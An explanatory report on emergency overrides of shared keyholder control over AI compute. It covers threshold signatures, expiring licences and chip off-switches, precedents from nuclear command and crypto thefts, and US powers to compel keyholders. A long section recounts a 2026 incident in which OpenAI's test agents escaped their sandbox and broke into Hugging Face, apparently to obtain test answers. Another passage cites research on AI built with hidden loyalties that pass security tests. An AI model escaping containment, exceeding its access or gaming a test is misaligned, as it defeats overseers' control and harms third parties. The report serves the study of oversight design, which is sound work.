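# Emergency overrides of shared control over AI compute

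## What is an emergency override of keyholder control?

An emergency override of keyholder control is a rule or mechanism that lets someone use a stock of AI computing hardware without first collecting the approvals it normally requires. Under some proposals, AI chips or whole data centres would run large workloads only with the consent of designated outside parties. Such hardware is called governed compute. The outside parties are called keyholders, because each would usually give consent with a cryptographic key, and the number who must agree is called the threshold. Under a threshold of 4 of 7, any four of the seven keyholders can unlock the chips. The proposals aim to prevent any one leader, company or faction from using a very large amount of computing for its own ends. A government that accepted such a limit would probably still ask for an override to use in a war, a cyberattack or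 a disaster.

These proposals are at a fairly early stage. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI from an engineering standpoint. Ansari gave cryptographic control by several parties the lowest of four feasibility grades, "speculative", and no prototype exists. Open questions in the review include how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, how much delay the approvals would add, and what should happen when a signatory does not respond. Development would also be slow. Even metering computation on the chip, a simpler task, would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years by an estimate Ansari cites, and the new chips would need about four more years to spread widely enough to matter.

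### Why computing power?

Today even a dictator depends on soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI systems better than top human experts at weapons development, cyber offence and strategic planning could remove that dependence. A leader could staff an army or a ministry with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI company could build systems with a hidden loyalty, which would pass security tests and act on that loyalty later. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to out-plan and out-hack everyone else.

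Computing power matters most for this last kind of exclusive access. The paper estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system. Every copy needs chips, so whoever allocates the chips largely decides who commands the copies' labour. The paper warns that senior people in an AI project may be able to direct extra compute to their own work, and that a head of state may be able to demand access on national security grounds.

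They expect scrutiny to fall in a crisis, when a head of state might deploy AI quickly under emergency powers and with little oversight. In one of their invented scenarios, a head of state uses AI to carry out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a foreign power gets the blame, and the attack is used to justify emergency powers. If governed compute had an emergency override, such a leader could invoke that too.

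The argument rests on reasoning and illustrative scenarios, and the paper states that all three dangers require AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. To spread decisions among more people, it proposes requiring several officials to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, and several staff to agree before anyone uses a model stripped of its safety restrictions. According to the paper, a determined leader could remove many such safeguards, but some, including technically enforced terms of service, would be hard for one person to remove alone. A lock on the chips applies the same reasoning to hardware.

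That last step comes from a separate literature on compute governance, which starts from the premise that chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and regulators can count operations. Manufacturing is also concentrated. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen plants could make chips below 14 nanometres as of 2023, so few factories would have to install the locks.

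### From request to expiry

Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early account of the idea, in which digital votes and vetoes would divide control over a metaphorical "start switch" for large amounts of compute. They called the proposal speculative and thought perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists control by several parties among the features that chip-producing states could require in new chips, and likens it to distributing a veto.

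The scheme uses ordinary cryptographic signatures. Each keyholder has a private key for signing, and the chips hold the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one. Suppose a ministry wants to run a large workload on governed compute, and four of the seven keyholders must approve. It sends them a request that describes the work and the amount of computing. The request includes a nonce, a random number that the hardware generates for that request only, so that nobody can reuse an old approval. Each keyholder who agrees signs the request. Once the ministry has four valid signatures, it has a licence, a signed permission that covers a limited time or amount of computing, and the chips run. When the licence expires, the chips stop or slow down unless the ministry has obtained another.

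The threshold determines how many keyholders it takes to unlock the chips and how many it takes to keep them locked. With a 4-of-7 threshold, any four keyholders can unlock the chips, and any four can keep them locked by refusing. With a 3-of-3 threshold, one refusal keeps them locked.

These designs rely mainly on permission that expires. A regulator cannot reliably switch off a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and with no internet connection, so the chip is designed to stop unless it keeps receiving permission. This works well against theft, but a missing signature has the same effect whether the keyholder refused, fell ill or lost the network. Some versions slow the chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND called offline licensing, in which a chip whose licence has lapsed falls back to 1% of its performance, so a job that needs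 one day at full speed would take a hundred. Ansari compares the scheme to a product that Intel already sells for unlocking processor features.

### Two designs: weekly signatures and an off-switch

In *d/acc* (2025), an essay on technologies that favour defence and spread power, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed putting a trusted chip in industrial-scale AI hardware, but not in consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received all three required signatures every week. The signatures would come from major international bodies, at least one of them unconnected with any military. Buterin wanted the world to be able to cut its available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, but he would turn to this only if liability law proved too weak. He repeated the idea in December 2025 in response to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium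 on data centres, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*.

The signatures in this scheme do not name a device, so once the three bodies publish a week's approval, it works for every machine. There is no practical way to authorise one machine without authorising them all. Buterin considers this a strength because it makes exemptions difficult. He thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects any ordinary regulation to exempt them.

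In a normal week, a ministry under cyberattack needs no special permission, because its chips are already running along with everyone else's. During a pause, this all-or-nothing property means the three bodies could help that ministry only by restarting all the world's industrial AI hardware. And since all three must sign, a single body that misses the weekly deadline for any reason would stop everything. Buterin calls the pause button an imperfect stopgap, since he expects a laptop to manage in about five years what takes a supercomputer today.

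In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) addresses a different worry, that ten thousand or more chips might be stolen or diverted and then run without authorisation. His off-switch consists of thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across each AI chip. Each block controls a simple but necessary function, such as adding numbers or routing data. Ten thousand blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would use roughly half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

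Each block keeps a usage allowance, a number that is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to an authoriser, who returns a licence valid only for that nonce. The block checks the licence's signature, raises its allowance by a set amount, and lowers it by one for every operation it permits. When the allowance is zero, the block halts the function it controls, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

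Because each licence is tied to one nonce, an authoriser can license a single data centre and leave the rest locked, which the bodies in Buterin's proposal could not do. The allowance starts at zero, so a data centre that loses power restarts with none and needs new licences, quite possibly while communications are also down. For network outages, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, satellite links and, in the extreme case, having someone carry the nonces and licences on a storage device.

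The basic design leaves out two things that are central to overrides: who decides on licences and what the chips compute. Petrie names national regulators or the members of an international agreement as candidates for deciding on licences. He recommends that several independent parties share control of the signing keys, mainly to protect against theft, and treats governance of the chips by many parties as a later extension. The allowance does not depend on what the chip computes, so a ministry with a valid licence could switch its chips to an emergency task without asking anyone until the allowance ran out. A ministry planning a power grab, meaning an unlawful or unconstitutional seizure or extension of power, could do the same.

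### Kinds of override

The most detailed discussion of exceptions comes from work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) defines these as security systems that combine a tamper-proof enclosure around an AI chip with an additional "guarantee processor". The processor can prove to outsiders how the chip has been used and, optionally, enforce rules about its use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how several states might share control over those rules. In the basic configuration, every approver, typically a major state or bloc, must sign each change. Each version of the rules expires after, say, three months, and a chip without a current version locks down.

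They recognized that if negotiations over the next version failed, every device in the system would stop. Worse, a state that had secretly freed its own chips from the system could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. They therefore propose requiring unanimity to change the rules but only a majority of approvers to extend the existing ones. They also describe operating licences that any one of several major states could sign, so devices would stop only if all of those states refused.

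A lower threshold for extensions can also be abused. After a new danger was discovered, all the approvers might agree on stricter rules while a few of them privately signed an extension of the old version and kept using it in their own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but with only three approvers, a majority rule lets any two force concessions from the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest further remedies, including chips that prove which version they are running, and leave the details to later research.

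A bypass held by a single official goes further, because it gives one person the power that normally requires a threshold of keyholders. For example, a president might hold a key that immediately opens a reserved pool of chips. If using the key also raises an alarm, leaves a record and leads to a later review, this is a form of break-glass access, named after the fire alarm behind a glass pane. The closest equivalent in the flexHEG work is an option that lets one approver's signature extend the current rules, but this only prolongs what everyone had already accepted. A president's key would open something new and restore the concentration of control that the keyholders were there to prevent.

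Allowing substitute keyholders changes who may sign but keeps the threshold the same. For example, if a judge who holds one of seven keys does not respond within six hours, a deputy named in advance signs instead. The designers would have to decide how long to wait and how to tell whether a keyholder is unreachable or unwilling to sign. Whoever appoints the deputies would also gain some of the keyholders' power.

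With prior permission, the keyholders give their approval before the emergency. Aarne and Petrie give the example of workloads, such as running a model that has passed safety checks, that the chips would always and irrevocably allow once certain authorities had approved them. A government could use such a model in the first minute of a disaster without contacting anyone, but it could not use the same permission to train a new one.

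The remaining possibility is hardware that keeps running when approval lapses but limits what it can run. Aarne and Petrie call these limits a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights. A chip whose rules had expired would still permit any computation on a small enough scale. They also consider accepting a full veto over chips for AI research, while chips that serve critical systems would fall back on the baseline. A baseline would make lapses far less dangerous, but they think it would be very difficult technically to include in early versions of the hardware.

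All five need a trigger, the condition that must hold before anyone may use them. For the baseline ruleset, the trigger is the expiry date, which a clock inside the device can check. A trigger such as "a national emergency exists" instead requires some person or institution to declare it.

### Overriding the system and compelling the keyholders

An override is part of the system's own rules. The keyholders know about it when they accept their keys, and the designers can attach conditions to it. Compulsion, by contrast, means forcing keyholders to give their approval. A court can order a keyholder to sign, a statute can make refusal a crime, or soldiers can stand over keyholders until they sign. No chip can distinguish a forced signature from a willing one. Compulsion is not technically an override, because the system still receives the normal number of approvals.

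A government therefore still has options if a design leaves out the override, but the location of the keyholders becomes important. For a domestic system, Sastry and colleagues suggest giving control rights to regulators, independent auditors or an international body. A government can pass laws that bind the regulators and probably the auditors, but would find an international body harder to command. A state with its own chip industry could also leave the arrangement by making chips without locks, but Aarne and Petrie expect this to happen gradually and give other states time to react, so it would be of little use in an emergency.

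### The two errors

If an override is too narrow, keyholder control can block a legitimate urgent use. The keyholders may be asleep, cut off, divided or slow. They may also be acting in bad faith. Sastry and colleagues warn that a right of veto could give enormous power to every party that holds one. In an emergency, a keyholder could demand the most in return for not using its veto.

An override can also be too wide, so that it permits illegitimate use. One form is false invocation, where an official uses the override without a qualifying emergency, either by misreading a confusing situation or by lying about it. Another is capture, where a faction replaces, deceives or threatens the people who control the override. Conspirators who control four of seven keyholders already meet the threshold without an override, but a badly designed one lowers the number of people they need. If a single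 official can bypass the keyholders, one dishonest official is enough to let an illegitimate user in. Buterin's 3 of 3 rule has the opposite weakness, because one silent institution can block every legitimate user.

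## In which emergencies would keyholders be too slow?

Slow keyholders do harm only when a government needs AI before they can answer, and that AI has to run on governed compute with no valid licence for the job. Many emergencies do not meet all of these conditions. For example, a storm forecast can run on a single chip, and a model already running under a licence needs no new signatures until the licence expires.

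Whether keyholders would be too slow depends largely on the kind of work. Running a finished model (inference) may need only the chips a ministry already uses. Training a new model, or running a hundred times as many copies of an old one, usually takes a large new allocation, and checking such allocations is the keyholders' main job.

### How long approval takes elsewhere

Nobody has timed keyholders of AI compute, but shared authorisation takes from minutes to days in nuclear forces, blockchains and supercomputing centres.

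American nuclear missiles are the fastest case. The president proves his or her identity with a code card, and the Pentagon then sends an encoded order to the launch crews. In each underground launch centre, two officers check the order against codes from a safe with a lock for each of them, then turn their launch keys together. The key slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. Five crews control a squadron of 50 missiles and any two crews can launch it, so the threshold is 2 of 5. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, estimated in 2016 that the missiles would leave their silos about five minutes after the president's decision.

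The crews are this fast because they only check that the order is genuine. The president alone decides whether to launch. Someone is also on duty at every hour, and the crews constantly practise with messages in a fixed format. Keyholders of governed compute could copy the duty rosters and fixed formats, but they would still have to judge whether a request was justified, so they probably couldn't respond in less than five minutes.

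Responding to a theft in April 2026 took more judgement. The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026) reports that a thief took about $292 million in tokens from the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO at 17:35 UTC on Saturday 18 April. The holders of Kelp's emergency keys paused its contracts 46 minutes later, at 18:21. The thief tried to take about $100 million more at 18:26 and again at 18:28, and failed both times. If the keyholders had taken five minutes longer, the first of those attempts might have succeeded.

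Part of the stolen money ended up on Arbitrum, a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain. Arbitrum has a Security Council for such emergencies, with 12 elected members according to BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH* (2026). A commenter on Arbitrum's forum said nine of them must sign. *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026), by the blockchain security firm BlockSec, reports that the council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, at 03:35 UTC on 21 April. That was 58 hours after the theft. Arbitrum's notice dates the freeze to the late evening of 21 April, American time, but this must be a mistake for the 20th, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared less than half an hour into the 21st.

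Kelp's keyholders only had to trigger an existing pause function, but Arbitrum's council had no ready-made way to move someone's ether without that person's signature. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), contributors wrote a temporary change to one of the network's core contracts so that the council could send a transaction in the thief's name. The council verified the change before signing. It also heard from law enforcement about the thief's identity, according to BlockSec. None of these accounts gives a breakdown of the 58 hours, but collecting nine signatures probably took a small part of that time.

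The freeze came in time only because the thief had not yet moved that money. Four and a half hours later, a wallet that BlockSec traced on Ethereum, where Arbitrum's council has no power, began to disperse about 25,000 ether. By the next day, 46% of the proceeds had reached new addresses or were being moved there, while 31% had been frozen or intercepted. Blockchain votes can be even slower. The lending service Compound, discussed in a later section, had to complete its own voting process before it could repair a fault.

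The closest precedent involving large amounts of computing is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium of 2020. The US government, IBM and other companies, universities and national laboratories offered supercomputer time to researchers studying the virus. *The COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell, Helland and colleagues, 2022) describes how the partners set it up within a week. Researchers could submit a short proposal at any time. A panel of scientists judged its merit and its need for computing, a second group matched it to a suitable machine, and the machine's owner gave the researchers access. The consortium aimed to decide in days, whereas an ordinary application for supercomputer time can take months.

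The consortium's reviewers were eager to approve good projects, and nobody suspected the applicants of planning to seize power. Keyholders would have reason to check applications more carefully and might take longer. But in 2020 the lack of a prepared arrangement caused more delay than the reviews did. The consortium opened in the second half of March, almost twelve weeks after China reported the first cases.

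### The always/never dilemma

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver described the central problem of nuclear command as an always/never dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they order their use, and never to be used without that order. Precautions that help with one aim tend to hurt the other. A coded lock on a warhead stops a rogue officer, but it also stops a loyal officer if everyone who knows the code is dead.

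The designers of governed compute would make the same trade-off when they set the threshold. Suppose each keyholder independently has a 90% chance of answering within an hour. The chance that at least four of seven answer in time is then about 99.7%, but the chance that all three of three do is only 73%. If each keyholder's chance falls to 50%, as it might on a holiday night, these figures drop to 50% and 12.5%. These estimates are optimistic, because an attack on communications could cut off several keyholders at once and some who answer will refuse.

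A low threshold speeds up approval but also makes it easier for attackers to obtain, as the Kelp theft illustrates. Kelp's system for moving tokens between networks relied on a single automated verifier, in effect a threshold of 1 of 1. According to BlockSec, the attackers fed this verifier false data, and it approved a transfer that had never taken place.

President Dwight Eisenhower dealt with delay by delegating authority in advance. In May 1957 he authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to get a decision from the president. Detailed instructions followed in 1959. The arrangement was secret, and the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published the first documentary evidence of it in 1998.

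Delegation meant that an attack on Washington could not prevent retaliation. It also let the commander who would use the weapons judge whether there was time to ask permission. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that a subordinate commander could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he faced a large Russian military action and could not reach the president.

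Keyholders could give much narrower prior permission for governed compute by approving one tested model for one defensive task. Hardware of the kind Aarne and Petrie describe could check that the chips ran only that model, though Petrie's simpler off-switch could not restrict the chips to that task. Nobody would have to judge whether an emergency existed.

### Missile attack

A missile attack would leave keyholders the least time to act. A missile launched from Russia would reach the United States in about half an hour, and one launched from a submarine near the coast might take perhaps 15 minutes. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond. Pentagon officials have used a hypothetical missile attack in a dispute over an AI company's limits on military use, which the next section covers.

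If defenders had to ask keyholders for permission after a missile launch, even an answer within five minutes could come too late. But they would also have no time to train, test and install new software, so they would have to rely on what is already in place. Most interception software runs on computers in the radar or the missile battery, and a rule for large data centres would not apply to those computers.

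A failure in the 1991 Gulf War better illustrates when approval could matter. The US General Accounting Office investigated it in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). Israeli data showed on 11 February that the Patriot system tracked missiles less accurately after running for many hours, because of a small error in how it kept time. The US Army released corrected software on 16 February. On 25 February, a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that had been running for about 100 hours failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day.

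If that correction had needed a large training run on governed compute, waiting three days for keyholders would have further delayed a delivery that was already too slow. The time pressure would have come in the two weeks before the attack, when officials knew of the fault and could have sent an urgent request with a full explanation.

A data centre could become important during a missile's flight if a government used a large model to combine radar and satellite data for early warning. Such a model would have to run continuously, so its permission would already be in place on the day of an attack. The main danger would be that this permission lapsed. After a power cut, for example, chips with Petrie's off-switch would need a new licence, which might not arrive before the missile. Backup power, overlapping licences and prior permission for that one model would reduce the danger without letting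 an official unlock as much compute as they liked for any purpose.

### Cyberattack

Intruders in a computer network can also move within minutes. Security companies measure "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first entry and their move to other machines. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the 2025 average for criminal groups at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. Salivio (2026), in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*, reports that the average was 65% faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes.

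Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and then hand them over to another group, such as a ransomware gang. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that the median time to this hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools while breaking in, so little is left to hand over. The 22 seconds is therefore not a measure of how long a defender has to save the network.

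In the Mandiant data, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, and for 122 days in espionage cases. Both companies sell protection and so have a reason to emphasise speed, but their figures are consistent. Intruders can spread within an hour, while victims often take days or weeks to notice them, and keyholders can delay a response only after that.

In the first half hour after that, defenders mostly need to disconnect machines and cancel stolen passwords. AI can help them spot the intrusion and may carry out some of these steps automatically, but only if it is already running. Requests for more compute are more likely to come later. Investigators may want many copies of a model to read through logs, or a government may want to search its power grid's software for the flaw the intruders used. A delay of hours could matter, because the same flaw may be letting intruders in elsewhere.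 Kutscher estimates that attackers now start to exploit a flaw on average seven days before the software's maker releases a repair.

### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

An attack in July 2026 was documented well enough to check what delayed the defenders. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, and had switched off some of their safeguards for the test. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. The timeline below draws on OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and on Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The clock times for 11 July come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of that reconstruction by the technology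 company noze.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June to 7 July | Took control of an OpenAI server that supplied software packages, then overloaded it | OpenAI staff investigated an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. They took the server offline on 5 July, fixed the known flaws and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 and 9 July | Found new ways through OpenAI's package service to the internet and took over an outside machine as a base | OpenAI did not yet recognise the escape |
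| 10 July | Found 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials and shared them with one another | |
| 11 July | Ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, created a privileged foothold by 19:53 UTC and gained administrator access to several clusters at 22:43 | Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings, but nobody connected them |
| 12 July | Explored the internal network and copied private test files | |
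| 13 July | Reached source code; last recorded action at 14:14 UTC | Hugging Face cut the agents' network access |
| 16 and 17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 and 20 July | Gained wide control of OpenAI's research infrastructure | OpenAI investigated a new alert, linked the agents to Hugging Face and began to contain them |

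According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours. On 11 July, they carried out 7,677 of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions, one every 11 seconds on average. Hugging Face's team, quoted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026), attributes the difficulty to the number of paths such agents can test, how fast they replace the ones that fail, and the volume of evidence they leave behind.

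At first, Hugging Face's main problem was recognising the attack. The agents' last recorded action came about 39 hours after they gained administrator access. There were warnings, but staff did not raise their priority or connect them in time. 11 July was a Saturday, and the company later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses a language model to sort security warnings eventually flagged the break-in.

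During the investigation, staff first sent the attack logs to commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on the company's own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. The disclosure does not include how long the refusals delayed the work. Staff were already fighting the intrusion when they retrieved some of the logs, which came from the agents' outside base, so faster access to AI would have sped up the investigation but probably would not have shortened the break-in by much.

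The designs in the previous section would probably not have required approval for this work, because it ran on the company's own machines and a current licence in both Buterin's and Petrie's designs covers any computation. Only a stricter scheme that checked every new use could have delayed it, and only if the job was large enough for the scheme to cover. A keyholder in such a scheme could have made the same mistake as the filters, since a request to analyse thousands of attack commands looks suspicious to anyone who does not know the sender. If approval had taken three days, staff would have lost most of the time that AI saved them.

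OpenAI had some of the world's most capable models and far more compute, yet it took longer to understand what was happening. Its responders had linked the internal activity to the hacking test on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the break-in. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) says this was how OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

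OpenAI's most urgent task was to stop computation, and it needed nobody's approval for that. On 20 July it shut down the hacking test and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. It stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July, nearly a month after the first alert. The delays came mostly from people not understanding the warnings they had. The response to a different attack might depend more on access to new compute, for instance if the target were a power grid whose operators had no capable model of their own.

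### Disasters, pandemics and long wars

Natural disasters tend to leave keyholders hours or days to act. The US National Hurricane Center issues a hurricane warning about 36 hours before it expects dangerous winds, and after an earthquake rescuers find most survivors within three days. AI can forecast the storm or map the ruined buildings from satellite images using models trained beforehand, some of them tiny. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) describes a model that makes a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip. Training it took about four weeks on 32 chips. A rule aimed at data centres with many thousands of chips could exempt such work.

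An earthquake or flood that cuts power and communications could leave a governed data centre without a valid licence. The satellite links and hand-carried licences that Petrie suggests might help, but faster keyholders would not.

A pandemic develops over weeks and may require large new allocations of compute, for example to screen possible drugs. These would run in data centres, so keyholders might well be involved. But computing takes up only a small part of the time needed to produce a medicine. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, a few days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The first volunteer received a dose 63 days later, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Waiting three days for approval to start the design work would have added three days to a process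 that took about eleven months.

Those three days could still lead to more deaths. When infections double every three days, as they did in some places in March 2020, an effective measure that starts three days late starts when the outbreak is about twice as large. A computing delay would have this effect only if everyone else was already waiting for the result, which is more likely for a forecast that informs a lockdown than for a vaccine. Reviews as fast as the 2020 consortium's would be acceptable for most pandemic research, and governments could get the forecasting models approved in advance.

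A prolonged war would probably produce the largest requests. Armed forces might want to train models on new intelligence, run thousands of copies for planning or update the software in their drones. A two-month training run can wait two days for approval. But if engineers revised a model every week and keyholders took 58 hours to approve each revision, approval would take up more than a third of every week. The keyholders could avoid this delay by approving a class of updates once, with limits on size and purpose.

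In a war lasting months, refusal is a bigger problem for a government than slowness. Some keyholders may belong to neutral countries or oppose the war, and they may turn down a request even after having time to study it. The government may then call the refusal a delay to justify an override. Such a war is a weak reason to bypass keyholders, because large military allocations are among the uses they are most needed to check.

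### Where delay would be costly

The strongest case for speed is a cyberattack in which the defenders need more compute than their licences allow. Keyholders who could answer within an hour, roughly the time Kelp's keyholders needed to notice a theft and pause its contracts, would be fast enough for most investigation and repair, but 58 hours would be too slow. No group that has to consider a request can respond in the first minutes of such an attack, so defensive models need advance permission to run. Missile warning needs the same arrangement, with more protection against lapses.

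Outside those cases, waiting a few hours would rarely do much harm, and in a pandemic or a long war, large new projects could usually wait a few days. A disaster that cuts off the data centre is an exception, but the problem there is a lost connection rather than slow keyholders. These judgements assume that governments use AI roughly as they do now. If they came to rely on very large models to run hospitals, power grids or air defence from minute to minute, a lapsed licence would itself cause an emergency. Prior permission would then have to cover much more, perhaps with a reserve of compute, which a later section discusses.

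## What powers can governments already use to bypass a keyholder?

A government that accepted keyholders without an override would still have its courts, police and existing emergency laws. To use governed compute, it would need both the machines and enough valid signatures to run them, and many emergency laws help only with the machines. If officials took over a data centre full of Petrie's chips, for example, the processors would stop giving correct answers once the usage allowance ran out. The most important powers are therefore those over people, above all the power to order a keyholder to sign.

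American law contains many powers that the government might use to bypass a keyholder. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) lists, in eleven sections, federal powers that officials might use to oversee the most advanced AI. It deliberately includes doubtful ones and warns that some would face serious legal challenges.

### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

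The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts that he considers necessary for national defence, and to fill them ahead of all others. The Act's definition of national defence includes disaster relief and the protection of critical infrastructure, so the response to an attack on a power grid would probably count. Agencies use this power by placing "rated" orders. Orders rated DX go ahead of those rated DO, and both go ahead of a company's ordinary business. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The Act also protects companies that comply from lawsuits by customers whose orders they delayed as a result.

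Rated orders under the Defense Production Act suit computing power because cloud companies already rent out processors by the hour. After a disaster, an agency can require a supplier to accept or reject a rated order within six hours, whereas ordinary rated orders allow a week or more. Delivery can take much longer. President Trump invoked the Act on 27 March 2020 to obtain ventilators from General Motors. The government announced a contract twelve days later, with the last deliveries due at the end of August. A cloud company could reassign processors already running in a data centre much faster than a factory can build ventilators.

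On governed compute, though, a rated order would only give the agency priority on machines that still needed signatures. The government might try to place a rated order for the signatures, since the Act covers services as well as goods. If a keyholder were a company that charged to check and sign requests, government lawyers could argue that signing was a service under the Act. The company could answer that its service is to judge requests, and that an order to sign leaves nothing to judge. The government's argument would be weaker against a judge or a regulator, who sells nothing, and the Act would be of little use against an international body that keeps its keys abroad.

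It is also unclear whether the Act covers AI models. In February 2026, Pentagon officials threatened to use it against Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Albergotti (2026) expected the threat to succeed but noted that Anthropic might sue on the grounds that the situation did not warrant using the Act or that the Act did not apply to software.

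Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may also reject a rated order if the buyer will not accept its usual terms, or if it does not supply the product. An AI company could say that its limits on use are part of its usual terms, and that a model without them would be a new product. The government could reply that it wants the same model the company already rents to many customers, with fewer limits in the contract. That reply is less convincing if the company has trained the limits into the model, because complying would then require new training. No court appears to have settled these questions.

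The one earlier use of the Act on AI was much milder. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an order that used the Act's information-gathering powers to make developers report their largest training runs and computing clusters. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Forcing a company to sign

Albergotti compares the threat against Anthropic to the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple, which is also the closest American precedent for a compelled signature. The FBI wanted to read an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. iPhones run only system software that carries Apple's cryptographic signature, so the FBI could not get in by writing its own version that removed the limits on guessing passcodes. On 16 February a judge ordered Apple to help, which would have required it to write and sign such a version. The order relied on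 the All Writs Act of 1789, a general law about the orders that courts may issue.

Apple refused, and on 28 March, before any court had ruled on its objections, the government dropped the case because it had found another way into the phone. According to Albergotti, the government used bugs already in Apple's code.

The dispute ended after six weeks, when the FBI got in through a technical flaw before the courts had settled whether they can make a company sign something against its will. A government that wanted to run governed compute might also look for flaws in the locks. It would be better placed than the FBI, since it could own thousands of the chips and start looking years before any emergency.

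### Taking control in wartime

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president take over communication facilities, which goes further than a priority order. Once the president proclaims a war or a threat of war involving the United States, he may close any facility for wire communication or put a government department in control of it, with fair compensation to the owner. This power lasts until six months after the war or threat ends. Congress added it in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The president can take over radio stations more easily, since a public disaster or "other national emergency" is enough.

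Wire communication in the Act includes the equipment and services involved in sending signals by cable, which almost certainly covers the fibre lines into a data centre. A court might well decide that section 706 does not reach the processors that train a model, because training is quite different from carrying messages. A president who controlled the lines could still cut a rival's data centre off from its users and its keyholders. If the data centre used Petrie's chips, this would eventually stop the machines, because new licences could arrive only by hand, but it would not help the president to run them.

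A president may also claim a power to seize property that no statute gives him. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three on 2 June that he had no authority to do so. The case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, is still the main American precedent against seizure without a statute. But the government had controlled the mills for most of the eight weeks before the ruling, and a large training run can finish in that time.

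### Agreements on priority access

Governments can also arrange priority access to compute before an emergency. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended that the Defense Department make agreements with cloud providers and other operators of computing infrastructure for priority access during a national emergency. The aim was to let the department make full use of AI in a major conflict.

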